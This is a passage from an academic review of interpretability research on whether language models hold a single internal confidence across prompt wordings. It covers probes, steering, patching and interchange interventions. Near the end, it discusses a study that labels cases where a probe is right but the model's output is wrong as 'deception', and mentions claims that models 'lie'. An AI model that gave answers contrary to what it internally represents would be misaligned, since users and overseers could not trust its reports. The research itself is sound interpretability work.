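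Translation gives every statement the same set of conditions. Mahaut and colleagues translated the statements into French and Polish and applied the probe trained on English. In the models with at least 40 billion parameters, the rank correlation between any two languages was above .7, and in the two Falcon models of that size it was .87 to .92. When half the statements are true and half are false, a probe that separated the halves perfectly but ordered the statements within each half at random would reach .75, so a correlation of .7 need not reflect finer differences in confidence. The higher Falcon correlations suggest that these differences carry over as well.

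Mahaut and colleagues also ran a Friedman test, which checks whether some languages systematically receive higher values than others for the same statements. They found such differences in every model and take this as a sign that the link between languages is not fully systematic. For a realist, this is the less worrying kind of difference, because the test responds to uniform shifts and, with thousands of statements, will detect very small ones.

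### Drift of the whole state

A much larger study, *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly measures the model's entire state. It uses 4,411 factual and mathematical items and 76,766 queries, which include the original questions, paraphrases, new formats, added context and translations. The researchers ran the queries on 16 models and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

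Every activation moves when the prompt changes, and much of the movement is the same for all items. To remove this common part, Shi and colleagues average each item's activations within a condition, such as paraphrase. They then look for the rotation, uniform stretch and shift that best carry the averages for that condition back to those for the original questions. They fit this map on other items and apply it to the item they want to measure. Whatever distance remains is the item's own drift. Finally, they divide the drift by the typical distance between two different items of the same type, which gives d, and convert it into a score:

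stability = 1 / (1 + d)

The score uses the median d over the conditions, averaged over the last quarter of the layers. At a score of .5, an item has drifted as far as the usual distance between two different facts of its type.

The common map accounted for 93.2% to 95.8% of the squared drift. A rotation that is the same for all items can still reorder them along a fixed direction, so this share can't be read as the wording term of the variance split, with only about 5% left for the interaction. For example, if two questions have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), a probe that reads the first number scores the first question higher. A clockwise quarter turn changes the activations to (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the same probe now scores the second question higher, even though the common map accounts for the change completely. The remaining 5% could also matter a great deal if it lay mostly along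 the confidence direction.

Average stability on factual items ranged from .30 to .64. In nine of the 16 models it was below .5, and the average item's remaining drift was larger than the typical distance between two facts of the same type. A separate comparison on three models found relatively less drift. Replacing the fact with another of the same type changed the score by .44 to .47, while a rewording or an added prefix changed it by .12 to .27. The main score also covers translation and added context, which may explain why its drift is larger.

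Drift was somewhat predictive of later answers. Shi and colleagues took items that a model had answered correctly in their original form, measured their stability on all but one type of query, and tested accuracy on the remaining type. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy under the new phrasings was 83.8% for stable items and 66.3% for unstable ones. Part of this gap probably reflects differences between the facts themselves, as familiar facts may have both steadier internal states and steadier answers. Adding an item's drift to a predictor of answer changes that already included the model, relation type and condition raised AUROC by only 1.2 percentage points.

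None of these results measures confidence. The state before an answer also contains the topic, the language, the expected format and the answer itself, and any of these could change while confidence stayed the same. One of the paper's experiments suggests that much of the late state concerns the answer. The researchers replaced the state under a reworded query with the state from the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the replacement came from another item with the same relation. Testing realism with these data would require training a confidence probe and splitting the variance of its readings over the same 76,766 queries.

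### Whether the value behaves like a probability

Even a perfectly stable reading might not be a credence, because credences must also be consistent with one another, as Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard requires. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested this consistency for pairs of statements in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Some are true, some are false, and some are neither because they involve invented things, such as a city called Norminsk.

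For each statement, a probe gives three probabilities that add up to 1, for true (T), false (F) and neither (N). A second probe does the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P." The researchers trained it with a rule from a three-valued logic. If x is true or neither, the conditional has the same status as P, and if x is false, the conditional is neither. One underlying distribution can produce all the readings only if they satisfy four constraints:

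T(P given x) ≤ T(P)

F(P given x) ≤ F(P)

F(x) ≤ N(P given x)

N(P given x) ≤ N(P) + F(x)

The first holds even though evidence can make a claim more probable. T(P given x) is the probability that the whole conditional is true, which requires P to be true and x not to be false, so it can't exceed the probability that P is true. Suppose the first probe reads .80, .10 and .10 for P, and gives x a .20 probability of being false. Readings of .65, .05 and .30 for the conditional would be coherent, but a reading of .85 for its truth would not, because it exceeds .80.

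At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four constraints exactly. To measure how far the rest were from coherent, Dies and colleagues calculated the smallest adjustment that would make each pair coherent, as a root-mean-square change per probability. The median adjustment was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words.

Neither figure is very informative by itself. The slack in the first, second and fourth constraints always adds up to F(x), which was often small because Dies and colleagues used only statements x that the probe had not classed as false. When F(x) is close to 0, the three readings for the conditional have to match those for P almost exactly, and the slightest noise breaks a constraint, so it is unsurprising that exact coherence was nearly absent. The small adjustments are also unsurprising, because both probes were trained on the statements' actual truth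 values, which are coherent by construction. A probe that recovered every label with certainty would get a distance of 0 whatever the model believed. The best result is for cities, where the facts are the most clear-cut, so it may reflect the probes' accuracy as much as the coherence of the model's beliefs.

Dies and colleagues treat the readings as estimates of the support a representation gives to a statement, and they say that calibrating a probe doesn't establish that it reads a unique underlying credence. An alternative method in the same paper supports this caution. It probes "x and P" as a single statement, and gives different estimates when the order is "P and x", even though the two conjunctions mean the same thing.

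The paper's main measure is how often the model keeps a belief when given another statement. For each statement P that the probe classes as true, it gives the share of other statements x for which T(P given x) stays above a threshold, set at the lowest value of T among the model's beliefs. The median over models was .88 for cities, .71 for drugs and .74 for words. Most pairs of cities are unrelated, so learning that Surat is in India should hardly affect confidence that Oslo is in Norway. Some of the drops below the threshold therefore look like an unwanted effect of context or a mismatch between the two probes.

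This kind of stability is weakly linked to behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar probed values but different stability, then challenged the model three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" On average, the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and below zero in one. If the result holds up, two beliefs with the same probed value can differ in how easily they shift, much as beliefs can differ in weight.

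In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how counting fictional or invented statements as true affects the true beliefs of 21 models. When they retrained a probe with the changed labels, it lost fewer than 2% of its true classifications for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for words. When they instead put 100 such statements in the prompt, models often stopped accepting more than half of the statements they had accepted as true. Retraining the probe leaves the activations for each test statement unchanged, so the low figures measure how far the boundary between true and false moved. They don't show whether the model's internal value would stay the same under a different prompt, so they can't establish that internal values are steadier than answers.

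## Evidence from interventions: whether one internal state causes the confidence under every prompt

A probe may give the same reading under every wording even if the model never uses that information when it states its confidence, so testing for causation requires steering and patching. A group at Google DeepMind has done the most detailed work of this kind, in three studies of how models rate their answers, withhold them and check them for errors.

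### Where a confidence rating forms

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked when a model computes the confidence it states. It might do so only when prompted for a rating, or it might evaluate an answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result, and retrieve it later.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and questions from TriviaQA. The prompt contains, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, and "Confidence:". The two positions that mattered were the newline token right after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating. The token just after the newline served as a control.

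Each position in such a model can use information only from earlier positions. The activation at the newline therefore can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If changing that activation alters the rating, the activation must already contain information related to confidence.

To build a steering vector, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 correct answers rated "Almost certain" and for 25 correct answers rated "No chance", and took the difference. Because all the answers were correct, the vector doesn't simply separate right from wrong. They scaled it to 3% of the usual length of an activation, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added or subtracted it in 200 runs for each position and layer. Steering at the newline raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The effect at the final colon peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect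 at the control token, at the first token of the answer, or at the colon just before the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues say that their interventions kept activations within the natural range, but by their figures this is true at strength 2 and not at strength 5. At strength 5, the cosine similarity between steered and original activations was .992 to .994, while the similarity between ordinary trials was mostly .998 or higher. But steering moved the control token's activations just as far without changing the rating, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the effect.

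The patching experiment first replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer) with averages from other trials. On 200 answers that the model had rated highly, this dropped the rating to the lowest class. The experiment then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because the model computes its rating directly from that activation.

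Noising is the opposite test: it removes the information at only one position to see whether the rating gets worse. The researchers replaced the activation at the newline with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Noising the final colon also partly disrupted them after layer 30, and noising the control token had no effect.

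The newline might still hold the answer rather than an evaluation of it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues copied the whole activation at the newline from one trial into another that had a different question, matching the trials for question and answer length. Ratings fell when high-confidence trials received activations from low-confidence trials, and rose in the opposite case. Swaps between two high-confidence or two low-confidence trials, which change the content just as much, changed the ratings less and in no consistent direction. The effect peaked at layer 26. Each condition had 400 recipients, but Gemma gave few low ratings, so the low-confidence recipients came from only 221 trials.

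### The route from answer to rating

Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions, and researchers can block it between chosen positions. Kumaran and colleagues did this and counted how often the first token of the rating changed. These are the results for the prompt with ten classes:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| The final colon can't read the question or answer | about 10%, no more than in a control |
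| The final colon can't read the newline | no more than in a control |
| No later token can read the newline | 20% |
| No later token can read the last token of the answer | 50% |
| Only the newline can read the last token of the answer | 20% |
| No later token can read any of the answer | 70% |
| Only the newline can read the answer | 40% |

Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer had little effect, so it doesn't evaluate the answer from scratch. It also doesn't need to attend to the newline directly, probably because the more than one hundred instruction tokens between them can pass the information on. The direct connection did matter in a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. There, preventing the final colon from attending to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, with the strongest effect in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the newline from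 attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. Information thus goes from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon.

But the last row of the table shows that 40% of ratings changed even though the newline could still attend to the whole answer. Some of the evaluation must reach the rating by other routes, perhaps through the instruction tokens, which come after the request and can also attend to the answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval of a stored evaluation as the dominant pathway, but not the only one.

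### Why an early state helps the realist

In the causal model c_ij = f_j(z_i) + noise, the credence z exists before the prompt turns it into a report. A state at the newline fits this description well. The prompts for ten classes, for a number from 0 to 100 and for a digit share the same text up to and including the newline. Later text can't affect earlier positions, so the activation at the newline is identical under all three prompts. No experiment is needed to show that any credence it holds is shared across these formats.

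Finding out whether every format uses the same part of the activation does require an experiment. Steering at the newline changed ratings under both the class prompt and the 0 to 100 prompt, but Kumaran and colleagues don't report applying a vector from one format under the other. This would be easy to test because the two vectors come from the same kind of activation and differ only in which answers count as high or low in confidence. If each vector worked only in its own format, the newline would hold at least two quantities.

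The guarantee doesn't extend to rewordings of the question. The question comes before the newline, so rewording it can change the activation at the newline and any credence encoded there. Kumaran and colleagues kept the wording fixed within each format and list small paraphrases as future work.

The swaps also do not separate confidence from difficulty. An answer rated "Almost certain" usually belongs to an easy question, so a swap may transfer how easy the question is along with any belief about the answer. Swapping between a right and a wrong answer to the same question would remove this ambiguity.

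The main result has held up fairly well elsewhere. It appeared in Gemma with the numerical prompt, with mathematics problems from BigMath, and with exam questions from MMLU, although on MMLU the swaps worked mainly in one direction, probably because nearly all ratings were high. It also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, but the steering effect was weaker, possibly because the high and low groups were "Likely" and "Unlikely" instead of the two ends of the scale. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, patching and swaps at the newline worked but noising did not. Probes found information about the rating throughout the later part of the reasoning, so the model could produce its rating without relying on the newline.

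### Deciding whether to answer

A model that holds a credence should also act on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from the same group, tests this with abstention. Four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They then saw the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer. (All of them had one.)

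GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, up from the original 63.7%. Its token confidence from the first round predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text in Wikipedia, or any measured feature of the question's meaning. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

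In another phase, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold and fell with confidence, but the models didn't apply the rule literally. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and under 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The wording of a rule can therefore greatly change how a model acts on its confidence, and a realist would attribute this effect to the response function f_j.

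For the causal test, the researchers steered Gemma at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". They ranked correctly answered questions by margin, defined as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, and computed a steering vector as the difference between the average activations for 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering. Adding the vector in layers 30 to 40 cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. Accuracy on answered questions was 53.7% with the vector added and 59.2% with it subtracted.

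Steering might change the model's confidence, or it might leave confidence alone and change how much confidence the model requires before it answers. The researchers tried to separate these with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the quantities it may pass through. Their measure of confidence was

M₁ = change in the best answer's probability − change in the abstention option's probability

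and their measure of policy, M₂, was the change in the abstention rate expected at a given confidence. Steering by one unit changed the log-odds of abstaining by −.82 in total. The path through M₁ contributed −.55, or 67%, and the path through M₂ contributed −.22, or 26%. (A direct effect of −.32 remained. The parts don't add up to the total because the analysis uses log-odds.) The share for M₁ was 71% when the analysis also took the difficulty of each question into account.

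The 67% is weaker evidence than it appears. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than the best answer. M₁ is the change in the difference between those two probabilities, so any intervention that changed whether Gemma abstained had to change M₁, however it did so. A better measure of confidence would be the best answer's share of the total probability given to the four real answers, because a general readiness to abstain need not affect that share.

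The paper compares this share in the rounds with and without the abstention option. For Gemma, the shares in the two rounds correlated at .58 on questions the model went on to answer and at .40 on questions where it abstained. The leading answer stayed the same for 78% of the first group and 67% of the second. Adding the abstention option therefore changed the leading answer fairly often, even though it gives no information about the question. The researchers suggest that the model reconsiders the answers when its confidence is low.

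### One representation, two readings

The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations at the colon before the answer, in the round with no abstention option. At layer 37, the activations explained 39% of the variance in verbalized confidence and 58% in token confidence. Activations at the end of the question, before the answer options appeared, explained none of the variance in either measure.

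The two kinds of confidence overlapped only in part. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in verbalized confidence than token confidence did. They also explained 45 points more of the variance in token confidence than verbalized confidence did. In all four models, verbalized confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs of .53 to .60 compared with .63 to .75. But it still helped predict abstention when token confidence was included in the analysis. The paper concludes that each measure captures only part of an internal state with more than one dimension.

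A realist could reply that verbalized and token confidence are both noisy readings of one credence. If so, the correlation between them should be roughly r_AB = √(r_AA × r_BB), where r_AA and r_BB are each measure's correlation with itself when repeated. In the study of verbalized confidence, Kumaran and colleagues report a correlation of .63 between Gemma's ratings of the same trivia answers under two arrangements of the prompt. Token confidence hardly varies when repeated, so its correlation with itself is close to 1. The predicted correlation is therefore about √.63, or .79, but in the abstention study it was .37 for Gemma. The estimate takes the .63 from a different dataset and assumes roughly linear response functions, but the shortfall is large. A preference for certain phrasings can't explain it, because every answer was a single digit.

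### Why the same position gives opposite results

The two studies seem to contradict each other about the colon before the answer. Steering there changed abstention by almost 60 percentage points in one study, but steering, patching and noising there did not change verbalized confidence in the other. The model may have two internal representations of confidence, one that forms as it chooses an answer and controls abstention, and another that forms after the answer and controls ratings. Or it may have a single representation that it uses at different positions for the two tasks.

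The difference between the tasks may be enough to explain this. In the abstention study, the model chooses among its options at that colon, so steering there acts directly on the choice. In the rating study, the corresponding position is the final colon after "Confidence", where steering also works. By then the answer is already in the prompt, so the model can evaluate it from the text of the question and answer and need not use what it computed before answering.

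The questions also differed. A multiple-choice prompt lists the candidate answers before the colon, so the model can already compare them there, whereas an open trivia question gives it nothing to evaluate until it has answered. The probe results are consistent with this. Probes at the colon before the answer explained about 20% of the variance in verbalized confidence for trivia and 39% for multiple choice, while probes at the newline after a trivia answer explained about 75%.

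The vectors may also represent different things. The abstention vector came from a margin that includes the probability of abstaining, so it may partly represent a tendency to output "5". The rating vector came from trials without an option to abstain.

The difference between the two tasks is therefore enough to explain the conflict over the colon, but it doesn't establish a single carrier. Other findings suggest two carriers, mainly that verbalized confidence correlates weakly with token confidence and that each contributes separately to abstention. An experiment could test both ideas by having the model answer an open question and then either rate the answer or decide whether to withdraw it. If intervening with a single vector at the newline changed both ratings and withdrawals, the same state would probably serve both.

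### Checking an answer for errors

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) come close to this experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked it to judge each one correct or incorrect. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its earlier verbalized confidence predicted these verdicts much better than its token confidence. Among the wrong answers, verbalized confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of .74, compared with .48 for token confidence, which is about the same as guessing.

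A probe at the newline predicted the verdict even better, with an AUROC of .986 at layer 30, against .908 for the best combination of behavioural measures, including whether the answer was correct. Here too, the newline comes before the model is asked for a verdict. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe also weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right (.614), which none of the behavioural measures did.

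Patching gave similar results for error detection and for ratings. The researchers measured error detection by d′, the difference, in standard deviations, between how readily the model accepts correct answers and how readily it accepts wrong ones. Gemma's d′ was 1.17 on the 1,000 trials in this experiment and fell to .09 when the researchers replaced the answer's embeddings with averages. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to .89, which recovered 74% of the loss. Restoring the next token had no effect. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered the full loss.

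By contrast, removing the newline's information by replacing its activation with an average had no effect in any layer. Doing the same to the last token of the answer reduced d′ to −.21 at layer 22, but only to .82 at layer 27. Replacing both at layer 27 reduced d′ to .31. The two positions evidently hold overlapping information, so either can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

A single position contributes to both ratings and verdicts, which matters for realism. But that position could hold a different quantity for each, and this study didn't use any vector from the rating study. The study is more useful against the rival explanation that question difficulty accounts for everything. In another experiment, Gemma judged wrong answers supplied by others. It distinguished them well from correct answers, with a d′ of 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, which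 question difficulty alone can't explain. The researchers also trained a probe to estimate how reliably Gemma knew the answer to each question. Adding this estimate didn't reduce how much the newline helped predict whether Gemma would revise a wrong answer.

### Interventions that change knowledge and confidence together

If a model's confidence reflects what it knows, damaging its knowledge should lower its confidence. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the last layer to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly. They then erased the subject of a question, such as a person's name, by setting its embeddings to zero, and restored the original activations one location at a time.

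Let m be the probability of the correct answer and p the probe's output. If the same parts of the model produce both, each restoration should bring back the same fraction of each:

(m_restored − m_erased)/(m_original − m_erased) = (p_restored − p_erased)/(p_original − p_erased)

For example, if restoring a layer recovers half the lost probability of the right answer, it should also recover half the lost probed confidence. In most cases this rule explained more than 60% of the variance in m. When the researchers instead disabled whole components one at a time, the size of the change in probed confidence explained a median of 33% of the variance in accuracy across 38 combinations of model and dataset, and the result was better than chance in 36 of them.

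Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty arises in the same parts that retrieve the answer. This counts against a separate module that estimates confidence from the question's surface features, but it is weaker evidence that a single credence underlies the model's confidence under every wording. They trained the probe to predict correctness, so anything that disrupts retrieval is likely to change the probe's output, whether or not the model uses the probed quantity when it reports confidence. The model could also have a separate value for each of two wordings, with both values depending on the same retrieval.

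### Swapping only the confidence

The swaps in the rating study replaced whole activations. A sharper method replaces only the part that supposedly holds the confidence. Let h_A and h_B be the activations at the same position in runs A and B. An interchange intervention changes run B to

h_B + P(h_A − h_B)

where P is a projection, an operation that keeps the part of a vector lying in a chosen subspace and discards the rest. When the subspace is a single direction u of length 1, P(h) is (u · h)u. Suppose h_A is (.9, 2), h_B is (.4, 5), and the first number holds the confidence. The intervention gives (.9, 5), which combines the confidence from A with everything else from B.

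Researchers can find such a subspace by training P, as Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They adjusted P until swaps between pairs of inputs produced the outputs expected under a proposed account of the task. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two bounds, and the subspace might hold the result of one comparison. They then used these subspaces to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly in new settings, such as another currency format, another language or rephrased templates. Their best method, which checks whether the swapped state still produces the expected output, outperformed all others in 8 of 10 new settings.

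This suggests that a direction found by intervention may carry over to new wordings better than one found by correlation, but the evidence for rewording in particular is less clear. When the template was rephrased in a task about instructions, an ordinary probe on the last token had an AUROC of .648, and a probe on the causal subspace had .650. The swapping method reached .772 and the model's own output probabilities .739, but the difference between these two was within the margin of error. In a task about who gave something to whom, a probe on the parts of the activation outside the causal subspace transferred better to rephrased templates (.749) than a probe inside it (.665). Huang and colleagues also looked for the variables that solve a task, which are different from the model's confidence in its solution.

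### A test that could decide

The interchange intervention allows a direct test of whether a question has one credence under two wordings. Take a question whose answer gets a confidence of .9 under wording A and .4 under wording B, with the same answer supplied both times. Move only the confidence component from run A into run B at the newline after the answer, and read the new report, c_swap. The share of the difference that moved is

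s = (c_swap − c_B)/(c_A − c_B)

If the model has a single credence, the report should stay near .4 and s should be close to 0, whereas s should approach 1 if the model has a separate credence for each wording. A report of .55 would give an s of .3, meaning that 30% of the difference came from this component.

As a control, the test needs a second donor, a different question with a different confidence:

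| Explanation | Component from the other wording | Component from a different question |
|---|---|---|
| One credence, and the wording distorts the report | Report stays the same | Report moves |
| A separate credence for each wording | Report moves | Report moves |
| The component doesn't produce the report, or copies elsewhere override the swap | Report stays the same | Report stays the same |

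Kumaran and colleagues have shown that a model's reported confidence changes when a whole activation is replaced with one from a different question. The remaining test is to swap activations between wordings.

Some details affect the result. The wordings must differ before the newline, for instance in the question or in the instruction that precedes it. If they differ only in the later request for a rating, the newline's activation is identical in both runs and the swap changes nothing, whatever the truth about credences. A wording might also shift the activations of all questions by the same amount along u, which a realist can treat as a change of scale. Subtracting each wording's average activation before the swap removes that shift:

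h_B + P((h_A − mean_A) − (h_B − mean_B))

The researcher should train P on swaps between different questions and test it on swaps between wordings of the same question. Training on swaps between wordings would select a subspace that carries the differences between them, which would bias the test toward finding a separate credence for each wording.

In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, between 4.0% and 9.1% of fixed answers changed in confidence by .2 or more when an equivalent prompt asked for the rating. At that rate, 2,000 questions would yield about 80 to 180 cases suitable for the swap. The swap also requires access to the model's activations. The experiment used Sonnet and DeepSeek models, and only DeepSeek's weights are public.

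A complementary check removes the component instead of swapping it. Suppose reports under A and B are linear in the credence, with slopes b_A and b_B and independent noise. Then

cov(c_A, c_B) = b_A × b_B × var(z)

If the researcher sets the component to its average in every run, var(z) becomes 0, and the reports under A and B should no longer rise and fall together across questions. Any remaining covariance must come from something else that both wordings share, such as difficulty stored in another direction. The intervention could also remove the covariance by breaking the model's ability to give ratings. To rule this out, the researcher can set the component to several values and see whether the reports under both wordings change accordingly, and check that the model can still rate other things, such as the length of an answer.

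No published experiment seems to have run the swap between wordings or the removal check, though a little-known one may exist. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) comes closest. It looks for the components of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that inflate its stated confidence, then repeats the search with three other ways of asking for the rating, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?" Of the ten most important components under the original prompt, between six and eight were also in the top ten under each new prompt. The model therefore probably uses many of the same components when the request is rephrased. This overlap doesn't show that the components hold the same value each time, and the experiment didn't reword the questions the model was answering.

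### How such tests can mislead

Redundancy is the most immediate problem. In the error-detection study, the last token of the answer could make up for the loss of the newline, and in Magistral the reasoning could. A swap at the newline alone might therefore leave the report unchanged because the old value remains elsewhere, and this would look like a shared credence. Restoring information has a similar weakness. Teplica and colleagues found that restoring any one token of "Google Street View" did little because the model needed all of them. The remedy is to intervene on several positions and layers at once and to run the control with the second donor under the same conditions.

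A subspace can also seem to cause a report when the model never uses it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises with confidence, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but later layers would raise the report if it were higher. Let h_A be (1, 0) and h_B be (0, 0). Swapping only the first number does nothing, because nothing reads it. Swapping only the second does nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. But now take the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The projected difference is

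P(h_A − h_B) = (½, ½)

and the changed activation is (½, ½). Its second number is no longer 0, so the report rises. The diagonal would pass both as a direction that varies with confidence and as one that controls the report, although the model normally produces its reports in some other way. Training P to produce the desired outputs could easily find such a direction. Swaps of whole activations avoid this problem. For a subspace, the researcher can test its parts separately and check whether the changed activations resemble ordinary ones.

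Steering along a real direction can also give misleading results if the change doesn't last, as happened with some of the steered coin predictions in *Same Answer, Different Future*.

Finally, P is a linear map because an unrestricted map can find a credence almost anywhere, although a model may not store confidence along a straight line. As long as every input produces a different activation, some invertible function will assign each activation whatever credence the researcher likes and put the remaining information in other coordinates. After a swap, the function has to turn the new combination of coordinates back into an activation, and it can map them to one that happens to produce the right report. The swap then succeeds because of the function and not because of how the model works. Linear maps are much more restricted but can still overfit, so the subspace has to pass the same checks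 as a probe, on new questions and wordings and against a model with random weights.

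## Agreement between probed confidence and the confidence a model expresses

If a probe reads the credence behind a model's reports, its readings should rank questions as the reports do, apart from noise. Low agreement could mean that no such credence exists, that the researcher trained the probe on the wrong labels, or that the reports lose most of what the model represents.

### What the training labels build in

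A probe trained on a model's stated confidence agrees with it because it is trained to. Its success on new questions shows that the activations contain the rating, but a model must represent a number just before printing it, whether or not the number reflects a belief.

A probe trained on correctness has no advantage in predicting the confidence a model expresses, and it may track how often the model is right instead of how sure it is. These can differ on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which a model may repeat confidently. A probe trained on agreement among samples predicts how often the model will repeat an answer. Researchers can fit several kinds of probe to the same activations, as Kumaran and colleagues did with ratings and correctness, and each kind has an advantage in predicting the labels it was trained on.

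Training a probe on one elicitation format and testing it on another is more informative. For example, a researcher could train a probe on ratings from 0 to 100, freeze it, and check whether it predicts which bets the model accepts on new questions. The probe was not trained to predict bets, so success suggests that the model's ratings and bets depend on something in common. That common factor could still be question difficulty, unless the probe also distinguishes between different answers to the same question.

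*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison in six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses the activation at the end of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly, based on a direction that runs from the average activation for incorrect replies to the average for correct ones. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt urged them to answer in a fixed format. Those questions had lower readings along this direction than the ones the models got wrong. The training labels don't fully explain this difference, because they counted both kinds of reply as incorrect. They may explain part of it, because the "I don't know" replies were included in the average for incorrect replies.

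Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also captures confidence. It predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in nearly all combinations of model and dataset. It also transferred to new factual datasets better than a classifier that saw only the question's text, so it reflects more than the text itself. But it could still measure familiarity, since among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the highest readings were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The probe reads the activation before the model answers, so it can't be measuring credence in a particular answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its AUROC was only .50 to .60.

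### Disagreement without deception

Correctness probes are often more accurate than a model's own outputs, and some researchers took this as a sign that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined disagreements between probes and outputs in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of two-choice questions. They distinguished three patterns. In confabulation, the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe and the output do well on different questions. In what they call "deception", the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, though they don't claim that the model intends anything.

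Deception in this sense was common on only one of the three datasets, where confident probe errors were also common. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output had low confidence. Combining the two improved on the probe alone in four of six cases. On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to different prediction pathways. A realist could answer, as with Yamin and colleagues' results, that the probe and the output are noisy readings of one credence.

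The probe also had an unfair advantage because it learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled answers, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three datasets. They used only one prompt for each experiment, so their results don't show whether another wording would have produced the same disagreements.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

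In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe for accuracy and another for stated confidence. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, using three kinds of prompt. One asked the model to solve a problem, another asked it to rate its chance of success from 0 to 100 without solving the problem, and a joint prompt asked for both. The accuracy label was the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct. The probes were ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights.

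In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes' R² on test questions reached .55 for accuracy and .85 for stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below .04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably keeps separate subspaces for how likely it is to be right and how confident it says it is.

As with the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues, the angle alone doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and they correlate at .9 across questions. Probes with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their readings correlate at .9. In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the readings of two probes is

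r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ, so it ignores how the activations vary. It can also be high for probes whose readings are uncorrelated. For example, if an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 1 and 100, probes with the weights (1, .1) and (1, −.1) have a cosine similarity of .98, but their readings have a correlation of 0.

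Noise also pushes the cosine toward zero. Training a probe with thousands of weights on a limited number of questions can produce rather different weights each time. A useful control is to train two probes for the same quantity on separate halves of the questions. If those probes were also nearly perpendicular, the angle between the accuracy and confidence probes would be little evidence that the two quantities are represented differently.

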